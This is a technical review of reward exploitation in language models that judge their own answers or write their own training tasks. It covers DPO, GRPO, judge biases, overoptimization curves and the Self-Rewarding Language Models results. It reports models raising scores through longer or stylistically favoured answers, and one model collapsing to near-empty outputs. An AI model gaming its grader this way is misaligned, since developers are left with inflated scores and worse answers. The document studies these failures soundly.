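# Reward exploitation in language models that grade their own answers and set their own training tasks

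## How a model can supply its own training tasks and grades

Self-rewarding and self-proposing methods train a language model on data it produces itself. In a self-rewarding loop, the model's judgments of its own answers supply the reward. In a self-proposing loop, a model writes the tasks that it, or a copy of it, then learns to solve. Some systems do both. These methods are attractive mostly because human labels are expensive and good problems with known answers are scarce. The risk is that training raises the model's grades while its answers get no better, or get worse. Both the methods and their failures come from a few standard training techniques.

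### Fine-tuning, rewards and preference pairs

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a huge body of text. The resulting model can continue documents but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers usually address this with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on curated pairs of instructions and good responses (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

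Supervised fine-tuning only teaches a model to imitate. To train it to do more, developers need a reward, which is a number that represents how good an answer is. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Training shifts probability towards the answers with high rewards.

For chat models, the reward traditionally comes from people. Annotators mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, which makes a preference pair. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate network, the reward model, to many such pairs, then trains the policy (the chat model) to score well with it. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen earlier copy, the reference model, using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Wang and colleagues count four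 models that must be in memory at once.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, usually known as DPO. They started from a known result: for any reward, the best policy under the KL penalty has a closed form. Turned around, that formula expresses the reward through the policy, as the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the reference model does (times a constant β, plus a term that depends only on the prompt). In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, the prompt term cancels. So the policy can double as its own reward model, and one loss does the whole job:

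$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here s(y) is the reward the policy implies for an answer y, x is the prompt, y_w is the winning answer, y_l is the losing answer, π_θ is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training averages the loss over all pairs. Each step makes the winning answer more probable and the losing answer less probable, and the step is larger when the model ranks the losing answer higher.

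The DPO loss does not depend on who chose the preferred answer. Rafailov and colleagues mostly used human labels, but their closing discussion asked whether a DPO policy might usefully label pairs itself. "Self-Rewarding Language Models" (January 2024) took up roughly that idea.

### Language models as judges

A model that marks winners is acting as a judge, meaning a language model prompted to score or compare answers. The case for trusting judges is that they agree with people fairly often. *Judging the Judges* (2026) credits a 2023 benchmark called MT-Bench with popularising the practice, and cites over 80% agreement there between GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and human preferences. Rafailov and colleagues also checked agreement on summaries of Reddit posts. On close calls between their DPO model and its strongest rival, GPT-4 was about as good a judge as a second person. It agreed with people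 67% or 70% of the time, depending on its prompt, while two people agreed with each other 65% of the time.

But a judge's errors are systematic. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) documented position bias (most judges favoured whichever answer came first) and verbosity bias (longer answers won even when they were no better). Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, given a simple prompt, favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. After they added a request for concision, the judge's win rate for DPO rose from 47% to 54%, closer to the 58% from human raters.

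A model that grades its own answers may favour them. The MT-Bench data were too limited to settle whether judges do this, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle both images and text, found that they gave their own outputs higher scores. It also found that verbosity bias persisted and was worse than position bias. More capable judges may not show less self-preference, since *Judging the Judges* cites a 2026 measurement in which self-preference was not closely related to a judge's capability.

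### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

A program can grade some tasks. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. In the usual form, described in *DéjàQ* (2026), the reward is 1 if a maths answer matches the known solution or a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) was trained with rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct formatting, weighted equally. Its developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found such models vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training.

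The algorithm behind much of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy answers each question several times (64 times, in that paper). Each answer then gets an advantage, its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap on each update and a KL penalty keep the policy from changing too abruptly. The group average replaces the separate network that older methods needed to estimate the expected reward.

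If a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If six are correct, each correct attempt gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With a solve rate p (the share of attempts that succeed), the average size of the advantage is 2√(p(1−p)). This is largest at p = 0.5, so a solve rate of one half is an obvious target for a program that writes training tasks.

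GRPO rewards an answer only relative to the others sampled for the same prompt. If a learned judge supplies the scores, the update reinforces the highest-scoring of eight answers even when all eight are poor.

### Four questions about any loop

Training loops of this kind differ in who writes the task, who answers it, who grades the answer, and what gets into the training data. A data gate is any filter that determines what gets in. In every loop below, the model in training or a copy of it answers the task, so the table covers only the other three differences.

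| Loop | Writes the task | Grades the answer | Typical data gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable rewards on an existing problem set | people | a verifier, i.e. a program | none, or a difficulty filter |
| Self-rewarding loop | people, or a fixed model | the model, as judge | keep pairs whose scores differ |
| Training on majority-vote labels | people | the model, by vote among its own attempts | none, or a minimum level of agreement |
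| Self-proposing loop with a verifier | the model | a verifier | keep tasks that run cleanly and repeatably |
| Self-proposing loop with majority-vote labels | the model | the model, by vote | keep tasks on which the attempts partly disagree |
| Self-play on open-ended work | the model | the model, as judge | varies |

A majority-vote label is the most common answer among a model's own attempts, which the loop treats as correct. In self-proposing loops, the proposer role writes tasks and the solver role answers them. Absolute Zero, a system from May 2025, is the best-known loop in which a model writes tasks and a code executor checks them.

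Despite what DeepSeek's developers saw, using a model as the grader has some advantages. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares learned graders with rule-based checkers. Rule-based checkers give clear pass-or-fail verdicts, but they need problems with accessible answers, and most give feedback only at the end of a long chain of reasoning. Learned graders work on new questions and in fields without reference answers, and they can grade individual steps. However, they generalise unreliably when the subject, difficulty or answer format changes, and a loop that writes its own tasks is likely to change all three.

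### Reward exploitation and the overoptimization curve

Reward exploitation, which most of the literature calls reward hacking, means raising the reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. Overoptimization is a more severe case, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* as the regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward.

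Tracking true quality during training requires true labels throughout, and human labels at that volume cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human labelers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Throughout, they also scored the answers with the gold model.

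The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, peaked, and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that simple formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The α term is the early gain and the β term is the damage. This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the β in DPO. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α/(2β). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it up to n = 60,000. In their setup, a KL penalty did not raise the peak and had an effect like early stopping, though they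 warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", from the experiment, shows how the curve can look for a single question. With ten samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. With a hundred samples, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 and −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes, which scored 0.95 and 0.55, so its gold score was higher than the sponge's. Single questions are much noisier than the averages, as Gao and colleagues say, but their gold standard was also a model with errors of its own. They list the gap between labels and what people want as a separate source of overoptimization that their setup could not capture.

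They attribute the fall to the proxy learning shortcuts that hold only for answers like those in the labelled data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy gives longer answers higher scores, and optimization then pushes the policy toward lengths where the correlation no longer holds. They did not test this interpretation separately, though they had seen optimized policies produce overlong answers in other experiments.

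Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning described the results well. Smaller models relied more on response length.

Aouad and colleagues studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the best achievable true reward grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and values of M from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that multiplies √(log M) by only about 1.4. The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula, since plain log M fitted almost equally well with the smallest proxy. Either way, each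 additional comparison raises the peak by less, and the safe amount of optimization grows only with the logarithm of M.

### When the grader or the task writer is in training too

In the 2022 experiment each proxy stayed frozen, so its mistakes were the same throughout, and a developer who stopped near the peak would have kept most of the gain. The usual remedy for overoptimization is to retrain the reward model periodically on fresh labels for the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that if the coefficients stay constant and a total distance d is split evenly into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, the final gold score should rise by βd·log k. *DeepSeekMath* describes a similar procedure, in which the reward model keeps learning from the current policy's samples plus 10% older data, and a rule that checks the answers provides the labels. In both cases the new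 labels come from outside the policy.

A self-rewarding loop also gets new labels every round, but from the model itself. Suppose the judge slightly overrates answers that end with a confident summary. In the first round, answers with summaries win more of the preference pairs, and DPO makes them more common. In the second round, nearly every answer has a summary, so the judge is comparing short summaries with long ones. The judge shares its weights with the policy, so it has changed too, and may now favor summaries even more. Random grading errors would mostly cancel across thousands of pairs, but a consistent bias enters the training data and reappears in the model trained on it.

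There is a real argument on the other side. Liu and colleagues report evidence, mainly from maths and coding, that a model's skill as a grader goes along with its skill at reasoning. If so, better answers and better judging could arrive together, and a model may also know things from pretraining that it can use when comparing answers and fails to use when writing them. But a loop can only draw out knowledge of that sort. Labels that a model invents for itself carry no new information about what people want, and in the picture that Aouad and colleagues give, it is information about the true reward that sets the ceiling. (Their theorem assumes comparisons chosen in advance, so this is an extrapolation.)

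Errors by the proposer, the role that writes the tasks, spread differently. A proposer commonly earns its reward from the solver's results, for instance by setting tasks that the solver gets right on about half its attempts. An ambiguous question can split the attempts just as a hard one does, because the solver interprets it differently from one attempt to the next. If both kinds of question earn the same reward, training makes ambiguous questions more frequent, the solver learns from whatever labels the loop attached to them, and the proposer's next reward depends on that solver. Checking answers by running a program prevents some of this, because the program's output does not depend on what either role has learned. However, the check cannot show whether a task was worth solving, so a proposer can still earn rewards for valid tasks that teach the solver almost nothing.

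## The first self-rewarding language models (January 2024)

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University trained a single model both to answer prompts and to score the answers, then updated it with DPO on preference pairs labeled by its own scores. Rafailov and colleagues had raised the possibility of this kind of self-labeling but had not tried it.

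Yuan and colleagues wanted to get around a bottleneck in RLHF, where the reward model usually stays frozen while the policy improves. In slides for their conference talk, they add that people find it harder to judge answers as models get better, especially answers that are long or need expertise. Models keep improving when they get good judgments, and GPT-4 seemed to judge fairly well, so Yuan and colleagues trained a model on its own judgments of its answers.

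Most of the training procedure already existed. A month earlier, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) had introduced iterative DPO in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on human preference pairs, sampled four new answers to each of 20,000 unlabelled instructions, and scored them with a reward model. The best and worst answers to each instruction formed a new pair, and a second DPO run used the old and new pairs together. The win rate against an older OpenAI model, as judged by a language model, rose from 50.2% to 53.6%. Three of the four researchers also worked on the self-rewarding paper, which replaced the fixed reward model with the model being trained and removed the human preference pairs from the DPO step.

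### The seed data and the judging prompt

The starting model, M0, was the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2. Supervised fine-tuning on two small seed sets produced M1. Both sets came from Open Assistant, a public collection of prompts with several human-written replies that people had ranked.

The seed set for answering was 3,200 English prompts with their top-ranked replies. The seed set for judging had to be built, because Open Assistant has rankings but no scores or written justifications. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the answering data alone (their baseline) and had it write an evaluation of each reply. They kept an evaluation only if its scores put the replies in the same order as the human rankings. They also threw out some of the evaluations that gave a 4, the most common score, because there were so many of them. That left 1,630 training examples, plus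 541 held back for testing.

The judging prompt describes a scale on which points add up:

- one point if the answer is relevant and gives some information;
- another if it addresses a substantial part of the question;
- a third if it deals usefully with the basics;
- a fourth if it is clearly written as an AI assistant would write it, and is direct, comprehensive and well organised;
- a fifth if it is perfectly tailored to the user, shows expert knowledge and contains nothing extraneous.

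The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words and then gives the total score. In one training example, a volunteer answers the question "Who are you?" by admitting to being a human pretending to be an assistant, and the reply gets 1 out of 5.

The judge's agreement with human rankings depended heavily on the wording of this prompt. Yuan and colleagues also tried an older prompt that described five quality levels and asked the judge to pick one. With the baseline model as judge, the additive prompt ranked pairs of replies in the same order as humans 65.1% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the older prompt. Scores from the older prompt were slightly negatively correlated with the human rankings (a rank correlation of −0.18).

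The additive scale also favours coverage over concision. Points two to four all reward coverage in some way, and the fourth explicitly allows some room for improvement in conciseness. Only the fifth point penalises padding, so a wordy answer can score 4 while a terse one that leaves something out may stop at 2 or 3.

### One round of the loop

Starting from M1, each round ran as follows.

1. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts. It saw eight example prompts each time, six from the seed data and two from earlier generated ones. Filters removed near-duplicates and prompts with unsuitable keywords or lengths.
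2. The model in training sampled four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each answer three times with the judging prompt, and the average became the answer's score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair. If their scores were equal, the prompt produced no pair.
5. DPO (with β = 0.1) trained the model on these pairs, which gave the next model in the series.

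Training on M1's pairs produced M2, and training on M2's pairs produced M3. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is ordinary fine-tuning on human data, so M3 had gone through two self-rewarding rounds.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" used a fixed prompt writer for convenience, so its models graded their own answers but did not set their own training tasks. In a small check, M1, M2 and M3 could each write novel prompts in 30 out of 30 cases, although M2 and M3 tended to answer them too.

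Human judgments influenced the later rounds only through the example prompts and what M1 had learned from the seed data. Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, remained as an outside judge. During DPO, Yuan and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare its answers on 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint, to decide when to stop. Gao and colleagues' work on overoptimization suggests that stopping early helps a lot, so this was a real safeguard, but only against faults that Claude 2 does not share.

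Two further experiments tested the importance of the preference pairs and the judging seed data. In the first, Yuan and colleagues dropped the pairs and fine-tuned only on 11,254 answers that had scored a perfect 5. The resulting model was no better than the baseline (29% wins against 30%), so the losing answers apparently provided much of the training signal. In the second, they left out the judging seed data. That model often failed to give a score in the right format, and the scores it did give were mostly 4, so two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 pairs. The models still improved, but much less.

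Scores may also have bunched together in the main experiment. M1 produced 3,964 pairs and M2 produced 6,942. The ICML version of the paper gives the number of prompts as about 5,000 for M1 and 15,000 for M2, so the share of prompts that yielded a pair fell from roughly 79% to 46%. Yuan and colleagues do not comment on the drop. More ties would explain it, but so would more evaluations without a usable score.

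"Self-Rewarding Language Models" includes one of M1's pairs in full. The prompt asks for tips on taking better photos with a smartphone. Both answers are numbered lists of the same eight tips, in nearly the same order and often in the same words. The preferred answer names three editing apps and ends with a sentence on the importance of practice. The difference seems too small for anyone to feel strongly about, but DPO treats this pair like any other.

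### What changed from round to round

| Measure | What decides the result | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10 | GPT-4 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval, in characters | a count | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Judge puts a pair of replies in the human order | human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
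| School maths problems (GSM8K) | reference answers | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | reference answers | 35.48% | 33.07% | 31.86% |
| Science exam questions (ARC-Challenge) | reference answers | 57.51% | 54.51% | 53.13% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | reference answers | 69.34% | 69.31% | 69.37% |

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. M3's win rate of 20.44% was higher than those of Claude 2 (17.19%) and Llama 2 Chat (13.87%), which Meta had aligned with over a million human annotations. The paper drew attention in large part because Yuan and colleagues had started from a few thousand examples.

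They also ran direct comparisons on 256 other prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a split decision counted as a tie, to control for position bias. M1 won about as often as the baseline (30.5% to 30.9%). M2 beat M1 by 55.5% to 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 by 47.7% to 12.5%.

In the conference version, Yuan and colleagues added a fourth model, which reached 22.97% on AlpacaEval. The successive gains shrank from 5.44 to 5.06 to 2.53 percentage points, and they expected the scores to plateau.

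### Whether the answers got better

The evidence that M3 answers better than M1 comes mainly from GPT-4's judgments, and GPT-4 was known to favor long answers. M3's answers were 2.3 times as long as M1's. Yuan and colleagues reported the lengths and said they might be a factor in the results, but did not correct for them. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), adjusting for length raised the AlpacaEval benchmark's correlation with human votes on the Chatbot Arena website from 0.94 to 0.98.

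A win under GPT-4 therefore shows that GPT-4 prefers the answer, which is evidence of quality only to the extent that GPT-4's errors differ from those of the judge inside the loop. If both reward thoroughness past the point where it helps, training against one will raise scores from the other. Using a different model as evaluator protects against quirks peculiar to Llama 2, and not against a bias that most language models have in common. (There is also an oddity on AlpacaEval, where the evaluator was the same version of GPT-4 Turbo that wrote the reference answers. Any self-preference there would lower every model's win rate, so it should not create a trend.)

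Yuan and colleagues also ran a human evaluation, in which three of the researchers compared each model's answers with the baseline's on 50 of the test prompts, without knowing which was which. Later models won by larger margins, in agreement with GPT-4's judgments. This is the paper's best evidence of real improvement, but the sample is small, the raters had designed the method, and they could still see that one answer was twice as long as the other.

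Results were worse on the benchmarks with reference answers. Seven of the nine scores fell in the first self-rewarding round and again in the second, although Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly maintained, which was true of MMLU. They reasonably point out that the training prompts had little to do with these skills, and that human-feedback training had caused similar losses in OpenAI's earlier work. Five of the nine are also multiple-choice tests scored by which option the model assigns the highest probability, which poorly reflects how people use a chat model. But this does not apply to the school maths or the factual questions, where the model has to produce the answer. M3 still scored well above the baseline on maths (57.70% against 50.72%), but all of that advantage came from the seed data, and the self-rewarding rounds reduced it.

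The gains also varied by subject. On AlpacaEval, mathematics and logical reasoning hardly improved. In the reasoning category of MT-Bench, M3 scored 4.80, above M1's 4.35 but below the baseline's 5.30, while scores for writing and role-play rose. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their training mostly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. That seems right to me, but the results would also fit a model that has mainly learned to present its knowledge at greater length, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

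### Whether the judging got better

The evidence that the model became a better judge is stronger, because Yuan and colleagues compared its scores with human rankings of the replies. On the 541 test examples, pairwise agreement rose from 65.1% for the baseline to 78.7% for M1, 80.4% for M2 and 81.7% for M3. Rank correlation also rose, from 0.279 for M1 to 0.349 for M3.

Most of that improvement came from the judging seed data, which had been filtered using human rankings and added 13.6 points. The two self-rewarding rounds together added 3.0. The test set is also small. If each example is a single reply to score, as the data format implies, there were about 190 instructions and a little over 500 pairs, so 3 points is about 15 pairs. One measure also fell slightly from M2 to M3. When M2 gave a reply full marks, people had ranked that reply highest 44.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for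 M3.

The model's judging improved slightly even though the self-rewarding rounds contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became better at following instructions in general, which includes instructions to judge by a rubric.

The test did not include the answers that the judge graded during training. Open Assistant's volunteers wrote the test replies, which came from the same source as the seed data. In the training loop, M2 compared four of its own answers, which were longer than M1's and much more alike. A judge can get better at ranking varied human replies while still choosing almost arbitrarily, or by length, between near-identical machine-written lists. Yuan and colleagues did not measure the judge's agreement with people on the model's own answers, or how well length alone would have reproduced the human rankings.

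### The virtuous circle and its reverse

Yuan and colleagues hoped for what they called "a kind of virtuous circle". The same weights generate both answers and judgments, so practice at one may improve the other. A better judge would label the next pairs more accurately, and those pairs would train a better model, which would in turn be a better judge. A frozen reward model cannot improve this way. If the cycle continued, the final model could surpass anything the original human data would have supported, although Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off in practice.

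The same coupling can carry errors forward. A simple model shows how much depends on the gap between the four answers. Suppose the judge's score for an answer is s = q + bℓ + ε, where q is its true quality, ℓ its length, b the judge's bias towards length, and ε random noise, all independent and roughly normal. The best and worst of four scores lie on average 2.06 standard deviations apart, so the winner exceeds the loser in quality and in length by

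$$\Delta q = 2.06\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_s}, \qquad \Delta \ell = 2.06\,\frac{b\,\sigma_\ell^2}{\sigma_s}, \qquad \sigma_s^2 = \sigma_q^2 + b^2\sigma_\ell^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

where each σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in its subscript. Scoring every answer three times, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces the noise and makes σ_s smaller. That makes the winners better on average, and it also makes them longer. If the four answers are about equally good, σ_q is near zero and the pairs teach almost nothing about quality, but they go on teaching length.

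In this model, Δℓ stays positive every round even if the bias b never changes, so answers keep getting longer, and judge drift would speed this up. Observed answer lengths grew by 460 characters in the first self-rewarding round and 1,000 in the second, but the larger increase may not be due to drift, because the second round also had 75% more training pairs. To limit length growth, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) excluded first-round pairs whose winning answer was longer than 2,500 characters, which is shorter than M3's average answer.

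In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) blame the forced choice between answers of similar quality. DPO gives a label on a near-tie the same weight as a label on a clear case, so the model becomes overconfident about distinctions that people would not make, and this mistake carries over into the next round's labels. They report that with models of about 7 billion parameters the gains may fade after several rounds, and they hypothesize that accumulated bias is the cause. They also doubt that models of that size can use a judging prompt well, which would limit the 2024 recipe to large models.

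*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for iterative self-rewarding, but the reward in its analysis is the log-probability that the current model assigns to an answer, so training makes likely answers more likely. The judge in Yuan and colleagues' loop scores answers against a rubric and can prefer an unlikely one, so the guarantees do not directly apply to it.

In the conference version, Yuan and colleagues said that they had not studied reward hacking, and that using one language model for the reward and another for the evaluation might need deeper analysis than they had done. They ran the loop in only one setting, with one base model. They did no safety evaluation, and the judging prompt does not mention safety.

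## How answers win over a self-judge through length and style

A judge that overrates long answers can pick the wrong winner in a preference pair. Suppose a model writes two answers to the same prompt, a short one that deserves 3.8 out of 5 and a long one that deserves 3.5. If the judge adds 0.5 for length, it scores them 3.8 and 4.0, so the long answer wins. DPO then makes answers like it more probable, and the updated model grades the next round.

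Even a judge with a fairly small length bias can often pick the wrong answer. This judge picks the longer answer whenever the shorter one is better by less than 0.5. If quality is unrelated to length and varies across answers with a standard deviation of 0.5, the judge reverses about 52% of the pairs that the shorter answer should have won. With a standard deviation of 1, it reverses about 28%. The bias reverses more pairs when the answers are closer in quality.

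The effect in later rounds depends on how the bonus varies with length. If the judge gives a flat 0.5 to any answer over, say, 2,000 characters, the pressure toward longer answers stops once nearly every answer passes that mark, because both answers in a pair get the bonus. If the bonus keeps growing with length, the longer answer always has an edge. Judge drift could also raise the bonus. If training on reversed pairs raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, the 52% in the first case would become 68%. But the bonus might stay the same or shrink, since the judge's agreement with people rose slightly in Yuan and colleagues' loop.

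### Early evidence from models that grade themselves

The effect can occur without any change to the model's weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a language model wrote essays, and the same model, under a different prompt, scored them and gave feedback. The model then revised each essay with the feedback in its context window, and the cycle repeated. Human annotators scored the essays by the same criteria, and the model's scores diverged from theirs. The experiment shows that a model can write essays that it rates more highly than people do. It did not isolate length, so it doesn't show which feature of the essays caused the difference.

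In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in length between winning and losing answers. Their method, DICE, replaces the judging prompt with the reward that a DPO-trained model already implies, the s(y) of the DPO loss. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from models already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. The answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards formed a new pair for further training. In the first round, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers.

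Chen and colleagues suggest that human annotators' preference for long answers probably causes this sort of bias. But the winners and losers in UltraFeedback were almost equally long, so the data alone don't easily explain such a large gap. The way the implicit reward is computed probably contributes. It is a sum over the answer's tokens, and for text that the policy itself samples, the expected contribution of each token is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. A longer answer therefore tends to get a higher reward whatever its content, and choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers widens the gap.

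Their repair subtracts a penalty for length before choosing the pair:

$$r_{\text{LR}}(y) = s(y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here |y| is the answer's length in characters. Each round uses a random search to seek the α that brings the average length difference between winners and losers closest to zero. With α = 0.023, the difference fell from 1,031 characters to −21. The table gives results for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained only on its self-labelled pairs. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. The length-controlled win rate is a statistical estimate of what the model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference answers.

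| Length penalty α | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 12.69% | 10.71% | not given |
| 0 | 13.32% | 15.37% | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 18.88% | 19.31% | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 14.40% | 9.08% | 876 |

Without the penalty, the raw win rate rose by almost five points and the length-controlled rate by less than one, so most of the apparent gain came from length. Doubling the penalty produced short answers that won less often than the original model's. When Chen and colleagues drew half of the training pairs from UltraFeedback, the model trained without the penalty had a higher raw win rate (19.08% against 17.67%) but a lower length-controlled rate (15.92% against 19.03%), so a developer who looked only at raw wins would have chosen the wrong model.

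Chen and colleagues also tried ordinary self-judging with a prompt. For Zephyr, the raw win rate stayed level from the first round to the second (17.81%, then 17.89%) while the length-controlled rate fell from 15.36% to 14.14%, as one would expect if the second round mostly made answers longer. Both rates rose for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so the pattern isn't universal. All of these figures may be slightly inflated, since they tuned one of the training settings on the same benchmark.

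*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* likewise controlled length when choosing pairs. One advantage over changing the training loss is that a developer can inspect the pairs before training.

### Length growth and collapse under twelve judges

More recent work mostly uses GRPO and a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) asked how accurate the judge has to be for this kind of training to work. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical questions from HealthBench, and the largest also on legal and financial questions from PRBench. Twelve language models served as training judges. Only one run used the same model, Qwen3 8B, as both trainee and judge. Three stronger models from different companies (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) scored the trained models.

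Their main result is reassuring, since cheap judges often trained models nearly as well as expensive ones. The judge that agreed best with the three strong models also did not always train the best model. But answers on PRBench grew longer under every training judge. The average length rose from about 1,900 tokens (legal) and 2,400 tokens (finance) to about 4,900, just under the cap of 5,000. By the end, the cap was cutting off between 35% and 96% of answers, depending on the run. In the finance run with the open-weight model GPT oss 120B as judge, the share of answers cut off rose from 9% to 96%.

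The training setup encouraged longer answers. A criterion with positive points rewards an answer for including something, and a longer answer has more chances to include it. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so even a small, steady advantage for longer answers becomes a full-sized update when the answers are otherwise alike. Plesner and colleagues also trained without an effective KL penalty, but they did not vary the penalty, so how much its absence contributed is unknown.

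Training can also make answers much shorter. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained against LFM2 24B, the weakest of the twelve judges, wrote 808 tokens on average at step 9 and about one token by step 49. Its score on the hard HealthBench questions fell from 0.08 before training to 0.03. LFM2's verdicts matched the reference verdicts about half the time on those questions, so its rewards carried almost no information about quality. One guess is that the model learned to write almost nothing because nearly empty answers avoid the criteria that deduct points, but Plesner and colleagues do not test any explanation.

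The self-judged run is the closest match to a self-rewarding loop. Qwen3 8B scored 0.16 on the hard HealthBench questions before training and 0.08 after training on its own verdicts, with little or slow growth in answer length. It was a decent judge by F1 score, which measures agreement with the stronger models. Its F1 was 0.76, the same as that of Gemma 4 26B, yet training with Gemma as the judge raised the same 8B model to 0.34.

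The problem probably lies in Qwen3 8B as a judge rather than in self-grading, because the same judge also lowered the scores of the 4B and 1.7B models, which were not grading themselves. In a screening test, it returned no verdict on 8.2% of criteria even after three attempts, the highest rate among the twelve judges tested. This may have contributed to the problem, but Plesner and colleagues leave the cause open. They also measured agreement on answers from before training, so a judge could do well on that test and still misjudge the answers that training produced.

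### Judges that dislike length, and judges that like a phrase

Not all judges favour long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how padding alone affects the preferences of five reward models, all separate from any model they might be used to train. For each of many school maths problems, they collected a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A fair reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

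None of the five models passed. An older one built on DeBERTa, a 2020s text-classification network, performed at chance when the answers had ordinary lengths but picked the correct answer at a high rate once it was padded, so its choices depended almost entirely on length. Several newer models sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length, and Fein and colleagues think this can overcorrect.

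Fein and colleagues also found that all five reward models preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front. When the hedge was on the correct answer, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The models also scored answers partly by how closely they resembled the writing of particular language models. Of these findings, the last matters most for a self-judge, because everything it grades is in its own style, although Fein and colleagues did not test self-judges.

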